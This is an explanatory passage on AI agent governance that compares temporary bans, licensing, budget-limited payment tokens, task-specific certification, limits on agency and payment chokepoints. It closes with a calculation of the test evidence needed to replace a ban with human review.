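Legislators who are unsure whether to ban an act permanently or allow it can ban it temporarily, with the ban expiring on a set date unless they renew it. This limits the damage if the ban covers the wrong acts, and it gives researchers time to collect evidence. But the ban can expire before anyone has collected that evidence, and companies that expect it to end may just wait until it does.

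In December 2020, New York State banned schools from using facial recognition and other biometric technology until officials had studied the risks. In September 2023, the state's education commissioner permanently prohibited facial recognition in schools and let school districts decide about other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. These technologies aren't AI agents, but the example shows that a temporary ban can lead to separate rules for uses that lawmakers had at first grouped together.

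Licensing bans an act for everyone except companies that an authority has approved. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Agents* proposes that Congress create an "Autonomy Passport", a step that companies would have to complete before releasing agents that can handle money, control devices or run code. A great many agents fit that description, so the authority would need many staff or would approve applications with little scrutiny. Licensing also favours big companies, which can spread the cost of an application over more customers.

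The UK may choose narrower permissions. Pinsent Masons expects rules under which a customer gives an agent a budget, such as £100 a month, and a digital token that works only for certain purposes and expires automatically. The agent couldn't pay for anything outside those limits, so the rules would resemble a ban with a small exception that the customer controls. This approach suits shopping better than company purchasing, where one authorised payment can be very large.

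A ban can also end when an agent passes a test. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models certification as a limit on expected risk, which regulators would have to turn into requirements an auditor can check. The agent would have to complete its task within its authorised limits and leave a record someone can review. Certification would apply to one task at a time, so an agent certified to book travel would need separate certification to pay suppliers.

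Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy propose measuring and limiting how strongly an AI system acts as an agent (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They would use representation engineering, which examines and alters the patterns inside a model. Regulators could then set different limits for different fields and a strict maximum for all of them. They would not have to list forbidden acts, but the approach depends on a measurement that predicts what the agent will do outside the laboratory.

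Any conditional ban needs a practical way to switch permission on and off. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that payment systems could provide "reversible chokepoints". A bank could block an agent's payments until the agent passes certification, and block them again if it later fails. No similar chokepoint exists for most deletions or messages.

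The test would have to be demanding. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that an act brings a $50 benefit, could cause a $1 million loss and costs $5 to review. If reviewers catch 89% of harmful acts, review becomes better than a ban once the chance of harm is below about one in 2,400. An agent could demonstrate that with about 7,300 test cases and no failures, provided the testers noticed every failure. Dropping the review as well would make sense only if the chance of harm were below about one in 178,000, which would take about 534,000 test cases without a failure to demonstrate. For acts with losses this large, a company might be able to produce enough evidence to replace a ban with review, but few could produce enough to let the agent act alone.
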